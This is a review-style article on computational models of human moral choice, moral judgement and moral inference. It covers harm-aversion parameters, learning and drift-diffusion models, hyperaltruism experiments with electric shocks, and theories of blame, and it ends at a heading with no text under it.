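# Computational models of moral choice, moral judgement and moral inference

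## Moral choice, moral judgement and moral inference

Computational models of moral cognition describe mathematically how people behave when right and wrong are at issue. They cover three activities. Moral choice, which many papers call moral decision-making, is deciding what to do oneself when the decision affects other people's welfare. Moral judgement is evaluating an act or its agent, for example as wrong, permissible, blameworthy or praiseworthy. Moral inference is forming and updating beliefs about a person's moral character from that person's actions. Psychologists have studied all three for decades, but the review *How Formal Models Can Illuminate Mechanisms of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* recounts that researchers had long used formal models to study perception and learning from reward before they applied them to moral psychology.

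Suppose a woman scrapes a parked car while reversing out of a tight space on a street that looks empty. She can leave her phone number, which will cost her a few hundred pounds, or drive off and leave a stranger to pay for the repair. Her decision is a moral choice. A neighbour sees her drive off and thinks she has done wrong, which is a moral judgement. When he then wonders whether he can still trust her with his spare key, he is making a moral inference about her character.

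Choice, judgement and inference all start from the same few facts (the damage, what the driver could lose by owning up, the lack of witnesses), but choice produces an action, judgement an evaluation, and inference a belief about a person that will outlast the event. A person's judgement also need not match their inference or their own choices. The man may think the act plainly wrong but conclude little about his neighbour if he knows she was rushing to a hospital. He may also disapprove of her driving off when he would have done the same, which makes his blame hypocritical.

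### Three methods that were hard to compare

Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018) point out in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* that the three activities were usually studied by different researchers using very different experiments. In studies of moral choice, participants made decisions with real consequences, such as accepting money in return for electric shocks to another person. In studies of moral judgement, they read hypothetical dilemmas. The best known is whether it is acceptable to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing several workers. In studies of moral inference, they read descriptions of good deeds or crimes and reported their impressions of the people who had done them.

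Each method has good reasons behind it, since the footbridge case, for example, cannot be staged, but their results are hard to compare. If people who condemn pushing the man also tended to refuse money for shocks, Yu and colleagues argue, this would not establish a shared computation, because the footbridge question records a verdict without measuring any computation. Finding no relation between the two measures would also settle little, since an imagined death and a real shock differ in many other ways.

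The reviews followed the same boundaries. The handbook chapter *Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) covered conflicts between moral principles. It explicitly excluded conflicts between principle and self-interest, along with stealing, cheating, giving, helping and hypocrisy, which together make up a large part of research on moral choice.

People can respond differently to the same moral dilemma depending on whether they are asked if an act is acceptable or if they would do it. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) asked 240 students both questions, in that order, about 15 moral and 9 non-moral dilemmas. On the moral dilemmas, the probability of favouring the sacrifice of a few people to benefit more was 0.43 for acceptability and 0.51 for action, so some participants said they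 would do what they had just called unacceptable. On the non-moral dilemmas, both figures were 0.89. The gap reversed when the victim was a parent, sibling or child, with probabilities of 0.38 for acceptability and 0.30 for action, compared with 0.50 and 0.58 for a victim with no tie to the participant.

This is decent evidence that people weigh somewhat different considerations when answering the two questions. It is much weaker evidence about conduct, because people answering "would you do it?" were predicting their own behaviour in a situation none of them faced. Asking the questions one after the other may also have encouraged people to distinguish between them.

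### Moral reasoning and moral conduct

Earlier research examined whether people who reason well about morality also behave well. Lawrence Kohlberg, whose account of moral development shaped much of this work, held that an action counts as moral only if a judgement of right or wrong came first. In *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), Augusto Blasi reviewed the evidence on delinquency, honesty, altruism and conformity. He found overall support for a link between moral reasoning and conduct, with qualifications in each area. The correlations were consistently small, according to *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action*, and Blasi called this shortfall the judgement-action gap. He proposed that moral identity bridges the gap, with people acting on a judgement when being moral is part of how they see themselves.

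James Rest gave a more general reason to expect a gap. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) describes his model, which sets out four psychological steps needed for moral behaviour. A person must notice that the situation raises a moral issue, judge which action is right, want to do it more than the alternatives, and then carry it through. Because judgement is only one of these steps, the driver may know that she ought to leave her number and still not do it. On this view, judgement and action should correlate positively but weakly. According to the review *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, Blasi found roughly this.

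Van den Berg and colleagues examined whether general moral values, such as caring about fairness or loyalty, predict particular acts. In the earlier studies they reviewed, significant correlations were no higher than 0.2 to 0.3, so values explained at best about 4–9% of the variation in behaviour.

A weak correlation is compatible with almost any theory, though. Judgement and choice might be separate processes, one process with different inputs, or one process whose judgements and choices researchers both measured badly. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only if each theory predicts specific responses to specific situations.

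### What a computational model is

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes a computational model of behaviour as a set of equations linking what an experimenter can observe (stimuli, outcomes, past experience) to what a person does next. For the scraped car, the inputs might be the size of the repair bill and what the driver would lose by owning up. The model also needs at least one parameter, a number that describes the person but cannot be observed directly. For the driver, it could be the weight she gives to a stranger's loss compared with her own. In the experiments with shocks, it is harm aversion (κ), which ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how much money a person gives up to spare someone pain. The equations produce a predicted response, such as the probability that the driver leaves a note.

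Fitting the model means finding the parameter values under which a person's actual choices were most probable. Suppose someone makes three choices. With the weight set high, the model gives those choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which multiply to about 0.50. With the weight set low, it gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.15, so the high weight fits better. In a real experiment, a computer compares many candidate values in this way, using many more choices.

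Fitting a model can produce meaningless parameter values, so Wilson and Collins recommend a check called parameter recovery. Researchers simulate participants with known parameter values, fit the model to the simulated choices, and see whether the fit recovers those values. Wilson and Collins add that success here is a best case, since real minds are likely to be more complicated than any model. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* advises readers of modelling papers to look for this check before they look at the results, even if they have to search an appendix for it.

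Model comparison is used to find which of several models describes the data best. Closeness of fit is not enough to decide this, because a model with more parameters almost always fits more closely. Wilson and Collins give the extreme example of a model with one parameter per choice, which fits perfectly and predicts nothing. Researchers guard against this overfitting by penalising extra parameters or testing each model on data not used to fit it.

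A model also has to be compared with serious alternatives. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, participants learned from a "Teacher's" feedback which unequal offers to reject. One model assumed that they learned a response to each specific offer. The research team had earlier found that this simple model described reasonably well how people learn to reject offers that leave them with less. But that fit did not rule out the possibility that people were instead working out the Teacher's underlying view of fairness, so the team built a second model on that assumption and compared the two.

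Model comparison can identify only the best of the models that were included. Also, the same equation can describe choice, judgement and inference even if different processes produce them, just as a straight line describes both a taxi fare and the price of apples by weight.

### Four components of the models

People who face the same choice twice do not always choose the same way, so a model needs some rule for getting from values to probabilities. The usual one is the softmax rule. For two options A and B with values V_A and V_B, it reads:

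P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

The parameter β measures how closely choices follow values. When β is zero, the person chooses between two options at random, and as β grows, she comes to choose the higher-valued option almost every time. If leaving a note is worth two units more to the driver than driving off, she leaves one 73% of the time when β is 0.5 and 98% of the time when β is 2. Wilson and Collins caution that very large values of β are hard to recover from data because they produce nearly identical behaviour.

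Learning models start from the prediction error, the difference between what someone observed and what they expected. In the simplest version, the new expectation equals the old one plus a fixed fraction of the error, called the learning rate. If the neighbour gives the driver a 50% chance of owning up to her next scrape and she does own up, the error is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, his expectation rises to 60%.

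Bayesian updating is another way to revise a belief. The observer assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses, multiplies it by how likely the observation would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the neighbour thinks she is equally likely to be considerate, and leave a note 80% of the time, or careless, and leave one 20% of the time. One note raises the probability that she is considerate from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. The second note changes his belief less because he is already fairly sure. A fixed learning rate does not account for how sure he is. The model of moral inference that Yu and colleagues describe still uses a prediction error, but scales it by the observer's current uncertainty, so beliefs change more when the observer is less certain of them.

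Unlike these rules, the drift-diffusion model predicts how long a decision takes. It assumes that a person accumulates noisy evidence and responds when the total reaches one of two thresholds. The drift rate is the average rate at which the evidence moves towards one threshold, and the distance between the thresholds reflects caution. A driver who cares a lot about strangers reaches for a pen almost at once, while one who is nearly indifferent hesitates and may choose either option.

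When the total starts midway between the thresholds and the drift is proportional to the difference in value, the choice probabilities follow the softmax curve exactly. Unlike softmax, the model also predicts response times, which help to distinguish a person who is slow through caution from one who is slow because the options seem nearly equal. To test between these explanations, researchers can fit one version of the model in which the threshold varies with the type of stimulus and another in which the drift rate varies, and see which accounts for the data better, as *What can evidence accumulation modelling tell us about human social cognition?* explains for a word-recognition task.

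### What brain imaging can and cannot show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nerve cells with a delay of several seconds. It can show that activity in a region rises and falls with some feature of a task, but not that the task depends on the region. Activity in a region also does not reveal which mental process is occurring, because most regions are involved in many. Concluding that participants felt empathy because a certain area was active is an example of reverse inference, which much early work on morality relied on.

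A fitted model estimates a hidden quantity, such as how attractive an option was, on every trial, and researchers can look for brain activity that follows those estimates. Yu and colleagues say that this removes the need for informal reverse inference. It does at least replace a loose guess with a testable prediction. But it doesn't help when two hidden quantities rise and fall together, and a region that tracks value in both choice and judgement may still contain separate groups of cells with different functions.

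To find out whether a brain region is needed, researchers have to interfere with it or study people in whom it is damaged. Tassy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same dilemmas, in which magnetic stimulation that disrupted part of the right prefrontal cortex changed judgements of acceptability but not answers to "would you do it?"

Assumptions about what a brain region does can also shape a study before anyone collects data. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) criticise the dual-process theory on these grounds, which holds that moral judgements come from either a rational process or an emotional one. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, they argue that nearly all the neural and behavioural evidence for the theory relies on untested assumptions, which lead to experiments that could not have counted against it.

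Six regions come up repeatedly in this research:

- The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low down behind the middle of the forehead, which researchers link to combining values.
- The striatum, deep in the brain, which responds to reward and helps in learning from it.
- The lateral prefrontal cortex (LPFC), on the outer side of the frontal lobe, which they link to representing norms and goals.
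- The temporoparietal junction (TPJ), above and behind the ear, which is active when people think about what someone else believes or intends.
- The insula and the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), which respond to pain that a person expects to feel and, to a lesser extent, to pain that someone else will feel.

None of these brain regions is dedicated to morality. A passage quoted in the review *Intelligence and Moral Development* describes moral judgement as the work of a distributed network whose parts have general functions, such as understanding consequences and mental states. According to *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, most modelling studies made participants trade off a moral norm against money, and few included a matched non-moral choice. Without that comparison, a signal that seems specific to moral choice could reflect trade-offs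 of any kind.

### One calculation or several

Researchers disagree about how much the driver's choice has in common with her neighbour's judgement and inference. On one view, both people make the same calculation. The driver weighs her few hundred pounds against the stranger's loss to decide what to do. Her neighbour weighs the same two amounts to decide how much to blame her, and works backwards through the calculation to estimate how much she cares about other people. Yu and colleagues defend a version of this view and name three kinds of evidence that would support it: similar models fit the different activities, a person's score in one predicts their score in another, and similar brain processes accompany them.

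Others think that moral choice, judgement and inference involve several calculations that feed into one another. Blame may require information that choice does not, such as what the agent intended, or it may depend on a prior estimate of what sort of person she is. If so, changing what the neighbour knows about the agent's intentions should be able to change the neighbour's judgement even when the costs and benefits stay the same.

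A third possibility is that moral thinking is better divided by strategy than into choice, judgement and inference. People sometimes work out what an action will lead to, and sometimes rely on how actions of that kind have turned out before. On this view, a driver simulating the consequences of leaving has more in common with a neighbour simulating them than with another driver acting out of habit.

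## The case for one shared calculation of costs and benefits

Yu and colleagues propose that people weigh costs and benefits to themselves against those to others whether they are making moral choices, judgements or inferences. Their account centres on harm aversion, a distaste for harming other people. This is a reasonable place to start because avoiding harm to others is a widely accepted principle and figures in most everyday moral experiences. Researchers still dispute whether harm is the essence of morality or only one concern among several.

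If the proposal is right, a single number for how much a person minds hurting others should help explain what they do, whom they blame and what they expect of other people. Testing this requires experiments in which all three involve the same costs and benefits.

### Three versions of one task

Each version uses pairs of options. The harmful option brings more money and more electric shocks, and the helpful option brings less of both.

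In the choice task, a participant called the Decider picks one option from each pair. The Decider always gets the money, while the shocks go to the Decider on half of the trials and to an anonymous Receiver on the other half. The researchers first adjust the strength of the shocks to each person's pain threshold. At the end, they carry out the decision from one randomly selected trial, so any choice may be the one that counts.

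In the judgement task, participants see someone else's choices between such options and rate how blameworthy or praiseworthy they were. The extra money and the extra shocks vary independently from trial to trial, so researchers can separate their effects on blame. In the version of the task used in *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 61 people rated 72 harmful choices from 0 (not at all blameworthy) to 100 (extremely blameworthy). They had faced the same 72 pairs of options themselves at least a week earlier, but did not know that the pairs were the same.

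In the inference task, participants predict which option another person will choose and then learn whether they were right. Every few trials, they rate that person from "nasty" to "nice" and say how sure they are. In one series of experiments, participants predicted the choices of two agents, one of whom demanded more than five times as much money per shock as the other.

### The price of a shock

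The choice model needs only the differences between the two options. Let Δm be the extra money that the harmful option brings and Δs the extra shocks. Its value relative to the helpful option is then:

V(harm) = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

The softmax rule turns this value into a probability:

P(choose harm) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·V(harm)))

When κ is 0, only the money matters, and when κ is 1, only the shocks do. Suppose the harmful option brings an extra £10 and 5 extra shocks, and β is 1. For someone with a κ of 0.8, its value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, which gives a 12% chance of choosing it. The same offer looks very different to people with a lower κ:

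| κ | Price per shock | Value of the harmful option | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | £4.00 | −2.0 | 12% |
| 0.5 | £1.00 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 0.2 | £0.25 | 7.0 | 99.9% |

Each price in the table is the amount of money per shock at which a person would find the two options equally attractive. Setting V(harm) to zero and rearranging gives this price as Δm/Δs = κ/(1 − κ). The offer above pays £2 per shock, which is too little for someone whose price is £4 and more than enough for someone whose price is £1. A person with a κ of two thirds has a price of £2, and so would be indifferent between the two options.

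Yu, Siegel and colleagues (2021) used the same relationship to design the trials in *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making*. They described each pair of options by the κ at which a person would be indifferent, Δm/(Δs + Δm), and spread these values between 0.05 and 0.95. Responses to offers whose indifference point is close to a person's own κ are the most informative about it, since almost everyone accepts a huge sum for one shock and refuses a few pence for nineteen.

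The size of κ depends on the unit of money. A price of £4 per shock gives a κ of 0.8 when Δm is in pounds but more than 0.99 when it is in pence, so researchers cannot directly compare κ between experiments in pounds and in yuan. The equation also treats the twentieth shock as being as bad as the first, so doubling both the money and the shocks leaves the price per shock unchanged but doubles the value. The person with a κ of 0.8 then becomes more decisive, and her chance of choosing harm falls from 12% to about 2%.

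People also sometimes press the wrong key, and a single mistake on an easy trial can distort the estimates. To allow for this, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues include a lapse rate, ε. They multiply the softmax probability by (1 − 2ε) and then add ε. With a lapse rate of 2%, the 99.9% in the table becomes 98%.

### Predicting and blaming other people

The inference model reuses the choice equation almost unchanged. An observer does not know another person's κ, so a belief about it, μ, takes its place:

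V_agent(harm) = (1 − μ)Δm − μΔs

The observer passes this value through the softmax rule to predict the choice. After seeing whether the prediction was right, the observer revises the belief:

μ_i ∝ μ_(i−1) + σ_(i−1)·δ

Here i is the trial, δ is the prediction error, σ is the observer's uncertainty about the earlier belief, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose an observer believes that a man's κ is 0.5 and sees him offered £10 for 5 shocks. She thinks there is a 92% chance that he will accept, but he refuses, so the prediction error is 0.92 in the direction of greater harm aversion. If we treat the proportionality as an equality for simplicity, an uncertainty of 0.3 raises her estimate from 0.5 to about 0.78, while an uncertainty of 0.05 raises it only to about 0.55. Yu and colleagues report that the full model accounted for 87% of the variance in participants' predictions in the laboratory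 and 76% online, and that it outperformed a model with a fixed learning rate.

For blame they use a regression, an equation that estimates how much each of several quantities contributes to a rating:

Blame = β₀ + β₁Δm + β₂Δs + β₃Δm·κ_o + β₄Δm·κ_s + β₅Δs·κ_o + β₆Δs·κ_s + β₇Δm·κ_s·κ_o + β₈Δs·κ_s·κ_o

The numbered β's are regression weights, unrelated to the β in the softmax rule. β₁ and β₂ measure how blame changes with the agent's extra profit and with the extra shocks. The remaining terms test whether these effects depend on the judge's own harm aversion. The choice task measured that aversion separately for shocks to others (κ_o) and shocks to the judge (κ_s). In the data, blame rose with the extra shocks and fell with the extra profit, and people with a higher κ_o cared more about the shocks and less about the profit.

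This is a looser match than the one between choice and inference. Suppose that judges used the choice equation with their own κ_o and blamed an act in proportion to −V(harm), which equals −Δm + κ_o·Δm + κ_o·Δs. In the regression, β₁ would then be negative, β₃ and β₅ would be positive and equal to it in size, and every other weight on money or shocks would be zero. The reported effects of κ_o are in the directions this strict version requires. But the regression leaves all of its weights free, so it could also fit judges who assigned blame differently.

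Yu and colleagues also apply the framework to people affected by someone else's choice. In an experiment on gratitude, a co-player gave up money to reduce a participant's pain. Participants felt more grateful the more pain they were spared and the more money the co-player gave up, and the money had the larger effect. The same two quantities, pain and money, therefore predict gratitude as well as choice and blame, although here giving up money counts in the co-player's favour.

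### Where the three activities overlap

Measuring everything in money and shocks also lets researchers study behaviour that involves two of the activities at once. Yu and colleagues discuss hypocrisy, moral influence and person-centred judgement as examples.

Hypocrisy involves both choice and judgement. Researchers define it either as condemning a choice that one makes oneself or as judging other people more harshly than oneself for the same act. The framework measures the first kind, hypocritical blame, by comparing two prices. A woman who will shock a stranger for £1 a time but blames anyone who does it for less than £4 is a hypocrite, and the gap between the prices measures how hypocritical she is.

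On the second definition, the framework can explain hypocrisy without assuming that people want to look good. Profit partly excuses harm, and people value other people's profits less than their own. A man should therefore see a £10 profit as a better excuse for his own harmful act than for the same act by his neighbour. If this is correct, people who care more about others' gains should be less hypocritical.

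Moral influence involves both inference and choice. To study it, researchers have participants complete the choice task, predict another person's decisions, and then complete the choice task again. Researchers can then see whether the participants' κ has moved towards the other person's, as it did in the 2021 experiments by Yu and colleagues. They can also test whether people with a low κ are easier to influence than people with a high one.

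Person-centred judgement, in which beliefs about an agent's character affect how people judge a particular act, involves both inference and judgement. To study it, researchers ask participants to rate the choices of two agents with different κ values. In one such experiment, both profit and pain had a larger effect on blame for the less harm-averse agent.

Hypocrisy is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the proposal, in which one κ governs both choice and blame. The woman in the example would need a different κ for each. Yu and colleagues suggest that hypocrites may represent moral norms adequately but fail to translate them into action. That is plausible, but it means choice involves a step that judgement lacks. The framework can describe both agreement and disagreement between what people do and what they blame, so showing that the two are related is not enough to confirm it.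 The framework would also need to predict how closely they are related.

### Sparing strangers more than oneself

Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, found that people on average gave up more money to spare a stranger pain than to spare themselves the same pain. This pattern, known as hyperaltruism, is the best-known result from the choice task. It contradicts most theories of altruism, which hold that people care about others but never more than about themselves.

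PsyPost's *Most people would rather harm themselves than others for profit* (2014), a release from University College London, describes how the researchers randomly divided 160 adults into 80 anonymous pairs, each with a Decider and a Receiver. Each Decider sat alone at a computer and made 150 to 160 choices involving up to 20 shocks and £20, such as 7 shocks for £10 or 10 shocks for £15. Deciders knew their choices would stay secret, which should have removed most of the fear of disapproval or revenge.

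Deciders could pay to reduce the number of shocks in some choices and profit from increasing it in others. They paid an average of 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p to spare the Receiver. To accept extra shocks, they needed 30p for each one to themselves and 50p for each one to the Receiver. Both amounts were 20p higher for the Receiver. A single κ cannot reproduce all four amounts, because it implies the same price whether a person pays to remove a shock or takes money to add one. Deciders seem to have been somewhat reluctant to increase pain above its starting level, whether it was their own or the Receiver's.

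Deciders also took longer when the shocks would go to someone else, and the most altruistic took the longest. Molly Crockett, who led the study, suggested they may have been making moral calculations. But in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (2017), Volz, Welborn and colleagues later found that people decided more slowly whenever another person was involved, even when that person received both the shocks and the money. So the extra time may simply come from thinking about someone else.

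The basic result has held up well. Volz and colleagues replicated it with 63 participants and a different task, in which people accepted or rejected offers that combined money with shocks of varying strength. Participants accepted fewer offers when the shocks went to another person than when they took both the money and the shocks themselves. In an online experiment with imaginary shocks, *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* (2020) reports that participants chose the helpful option on 46% of trials when a stranger would suffer and on 37% when they would suffer themselves.

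The name can mislead, though, because the Deciders in the 2014 experiment gave only 20% of their winnings to charity when they had the chance. Volz and colleagues also reversed the usual trade, offering participants money for someone else if they took shocks themselves. People accepted fewer of these offers than of any other kind, and those who were most reluctant to profit from another person's pain were no more willing than the rest to accept them.

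Hyperaltruism also weakens or disappears when no money is at stake. In *Social redistribution of pain and money* (2015), participants divided shocks between themselves and someone else. Only 15 of 47 (32%) kept more than half of the shocks, whereas over half of the participants in the 2014 experiment were hyperaltruistic. In *Social discounting of pain* (2020), participants chose whether they or another person would receive the more severe of two pains. They gave it to the other person 40% of the time when that was the person closest to them, 50% when it was the fifth closest and 57% when it was the forty-fifth. An anonymous Receiver is presumably more distant still, so people who demand more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves may still spare themselves when they have to choose which of the two suffers more.

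### What κ measures

κ cannot distinguish between two explanations of hyperaltruism. People may find a stranger's pain worse than their own, or they may find money less attractive when it comes from hurting someone. Either would have the same effect on κ, because κ is an exchange rate between money and pain.

The experiments without money favour the tainted-profit explanation, and so does a brain-imaging study that Yu and colleagues describe. In the more hyperaltruistic participants, the striatum responded less to money earned by shocking the Receiver than to money earned by shocking themselves. The researchers found no region where hyperaltruism was related to the difference between responses to others' pain and to one's own.

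Volz and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. When another person received the shocks, participants accepted similar numbers of offers whether they or that person got the money. If tainted profit were the whole explanation, they should have accepted more offers when the money went to the victim as compensation. But people usually care less about someone else's earnings than about their own, which could have cancelled out this difference.

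A more serious difficulty arises when the Decider avoids a loss rather than making a gain. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, gave 80 students the usual choices and a version in which they could only lose money. A choice between gaining ¥15 with 10 shocks and gaining ¥10 with 5 shocks became a choice between losing ¥10 with 10 shocks and losing ¥15 with 5 shocks. In both versions, the more harmful option leaves the Decider ¥5 better off and adds 5 shocks, so the two choices are equivalent under the equation.

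The students were hyperaltruistic when they stood to gain money, but when they stood to lose it, κ for others and κ for themselves did not differ significantly. Ordinary loss aversion does not explain this well, because it should make money matter more whoever receives the shocks. That would lower both values of κ but leave κ for others higher. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the weights on money and shocks separately. The extra weight that students gave to other people's shocks disappeared when they faced losses, while the difference in how they weighted money changed little. This suggests that concern about others' pain contributes to hyperaltruism, which one would not have expected from the brain-imaging results.

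Zhang and colleagues think this difference comes from how people see the task. Taking ¥5 for hurting someone looks like harming them, whereas accepting a bigger loss to spare them looks more like helping, and people may feel less obliged to help than to avoid harm. In a second experiment, 46 men completed both versions twice, once after a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin and once after a placebo. After the placebo, the men were again hyperaltruistic only with gains, and they were more likely to describe the task as harming others when they stood to gain than when they stood to lose. After oxytocin, they were hyperaltruistic with losses too, and more likely to see those choices as harmful.

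Hyperaltruism disappeared with losses in both experiments, so that finding looks fairly solid. The explanation is less secure, because the men rated the task only after making their choices and may have described it to fit what they had done. The researchers had also planned to recruit 60 men. Overall, people chose the more painful option more often after oxytocin than after the placebo, even though the gap between themselves and others returned.

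The framework treats κ as something a person brings to the task, but in these results its value seems to depend partly on whether the person thinks of the choice as harming or as failing to help. A shared calculation could allow for this if the same description affected choice, blame and prediction alike. But the person would then settle part of the moral question before the calculation begins, by deciding what kind of act it is.

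### Do matched tasks force the answers to match?

Yu and colleagues raise the main objection to their own approach. Using one setting for all three activities may force people to use the same calculation, even if they would use different ones elsewhere. Participants in the judgement task see a sum of money and a number of shocks and have to rate blame. They can hardly avoid using the two numbers, and it would be strange to blame someone less for causing more pain. Someone judging a neighbour in ordinary life might also ask what the neighbour meant to do, what they knew and whether they had an excuse.

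The objection greatly weakens the evidence from similar equations, and a related result weakens it further. The researchers built a version of the inference task in which participants predicted whether other people would score a certain number of basketball points in a given time. A similar model described those predictions, with a belief about skill in place of the belief about harm aversion. A good fit may therefore show only that people learn about one another sensibly, whatever they are learning about.

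Differences between individuals are better evidence. A participant could shock strangers for small sums and still condemn others for doing the same. But people with a higher κ_o also gave more weight to harm when they judged others, so choosing and judging appear to have something in common beyond the numbers on the screen. A general dislike of shocks could produce this link, but the regression also includes κ_s, which helps to separate that dislike from concern about shocks to other people.

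Participants had made their own choices before they judged anyone else's, however, and may have wanted to be consistent. In Contreras-Huerta and colleagues' version, the sessions were 7 to 74 days apart, with a median of 13. The researchers think people were unlikely to remember particular trials after so long, given the unrelated activities in between and the wide range of combinations. This seems right, but people could still have remembered roughly how they had behaved.

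One could also reply by testing whether κ predicts behaviour outside the shock tasks. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues had the same 61 people squeeze a handle to earn money, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. Aversion to harming others was not significantly related to willingness to work for others (a rank correlation of 0.10). A sample of this size could easily miss a modest relationship, and an earlier study by some of the same researchers had found one, mainly in how people treated others relative to themselves. Still, this result and Volz and colleagues' finding that reluctance to profit from pain does not predict willingness to suffer for others together suggest that κ measures something narrower than general concern for other people.

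This result also gives some support for using matched tasks. Concern for others seems to vary even between kinds of choice, so a comparison of shock choices with opinions about runaway trolleys would be even harder to interpret. Researchers must therefore choose between matched tasks, which may exaggerate the similarity, and unmatched ones, which may hide it.

Yu and colleagues propose extending the approach to other areas of morality, such as trust. Participants would choose whether to honour or betray another player's trust in an investment game, judge how others played and predict what others will do. Success would show that the approach works beyond electric shocks, but it would not answer the objection, because the three tasks would again be matched.

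They also acknowledge that tasks simple enough to model leave out some of the complexity of real life, and that a model which fits well may not be the best one available. Because of the second problem, researchers could run a more demanding test on the existing kind of data. They could fix the weights in the blame regression at the values implied by the choice equation, then compare the result with a regression whose weights are free. If the restricted version predicted new ratings just as well, it would be much harder to argue that choice and blame are only superficially similar. The test would still cover only judgements about money and shocks, and would not show what people do when they also know why the agent acted.

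## The case for judgement as a process of its own

When the driver in the opening example decides whether to leave her number, she already knows that she hit the car and that she didn't mean to. Her neighbour may not know either of these things, so before he can blame her for the dent, he has to work out whether she made it, whether she meant to and whether she could have avoided it. Several psychologists conclude that judgement has inputs and steps of its own, and that weighing an act's good and bad effects is at most one part of it.

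Guglielmo (2015) reviews the main theories in *Moral judgment as information processing* and sorts them by the question they answer. Information models describe which facts about an act people use, such as who caused the harm and whether they intended it. Processing models describe how people get from those facts to a verdict, and mostly concern the roles of intuition and deliberate reasoning. The two questions are largely independent, so evidence that people care about intentions does not show that they reason about them slowly or consciously. The disagreement with Yu and colleagues is mainly about which facts people use.

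### Four kinds of judgement

Different experiments on "moral judgement" have asked participants whether an act is bad, forbidden, wrong or blameworthy. In *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2021) argues that these are four kinds of judgement, which differ in what they apply to and what people need to know to make them.

| Kind | Example | Information used | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | "That's a nasty dent." | The behaviour or its outcome | 0.3–0.6 seconds |
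| Norm judgement | "You have to leave your number." | The action, usually before anyone takes it | Unknown |
| Wrongness | "It was wrong to drive off." | The action and the agent's mental states | 0.8 seconds |
| Blame | "It's her fault. She should have looked." | The outcome, its cause, the agent's intentions and reasons, and whether she could have prevented it | 1.6 seconds |

The times come from different tasks, such as recording brain responses and classifying single words, so they are only a rough guide to the order.

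People can call anything good or bad, but they call an act morally wrong only if they think it was intentional. Malle looked at 100 random uses of "morally wrong" in a large collection of American English and found only one that referred to arguably unintentional behaviour. The neighbour can therefore call the dent bad and say it was wrong to drive off, but he can blame the driver for both. Malle thinks people assign blame for accidents too because they use blame to get one another to take more care.

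The evidence that people distinguish all four is mixed. In one experiment that Malle describes, 65% of participants said it was permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of several. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of a second group should have called the diversion wrong, but 49% did. But the first group answered before learning what the agent decided and the second group answered afterwards, which could explain some of the gap. Malle also cites studies in which ratings of wrongness, permissibility and blame hardly differed.

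A more recent experiment produced both patterns. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) had 195 students read about either a railway worker or an AI program that diverted a trolley or let it run on. The students blamed the program more than the worker (44 out of 100, compared with 32), but their ratings of wrongness and permissibility did not differ significantly. Other students, who read about pushing someone off a footbridge, judged pushing more harshly than doing nothing on all three ratings.

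### The path to blame

Malle's account of blame comes from an earlier theory, the path model, which Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) proposed in *A Theory of Blame*. In this model, people reach a judgement of blame by answering a series of questions in a fixed order. They first notice that something bad has happened, then consider whether a person caused it, and then whether that person did so intentionally. If so, they consider the person's reasons. If not, they consider whether the person was obliged to prevent the event and could have done so.

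The neighbour's judgement of the dent follows the unintentional path. He sees the damage and establishes that the driver caused it, rather than, say, a van that pushed her car backwards. He decides it was an accident. Drivers have a duty to check behind them, so he considers whether she could have seen the parked car. He blames her if she reversed without looking, but less if the parked car was in a spot that no mirror covers.

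When the neighbour judges the driver for leaving, he follows the intentional path. The bad event here is that a stranger has to pay for the repair, which the driver caused by driving off. She knew what she was doing, so the neighbour considers why she did it. He may blame her more if she had a poor reason, such as saving a few hundred pounds, but may drop most of the blame if she had a good one, such as rushing a child to hospital.

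In the model, the answer to one question determines which question comes next, so the model specifies an order as well as a list of factors. Some evidence supports this order. According to Guglielmo, people who learn of a bad event and can ask for more information request it in the order that the model predicts, even under strong time pressure. But people may ask questions in one order and combine the answers in another, and this evidence comes from two of the researchers who proposed the model.

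Other researchers doubt that the path runs in one direction. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that people may go back and forth between judging cause and assigning blame, with each affecting the other. Under the model, the steps are also necessary and sufficient for blaming someone who has violated a norm. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, study a possible exception, since people sometimes blame a victim who has violated no norm.

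Blame also needs more information than choice because people who blame others in public may have to justify it. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* describes how communities set standards of evidence for blame and expect those who express it to meet them. The steps of the path model then also serve as a list of the evidence that counts. A person deciding what to do may also have to explain her choice later, but she does not have to prove that she is the one making it.

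### Separating wrongness from blame

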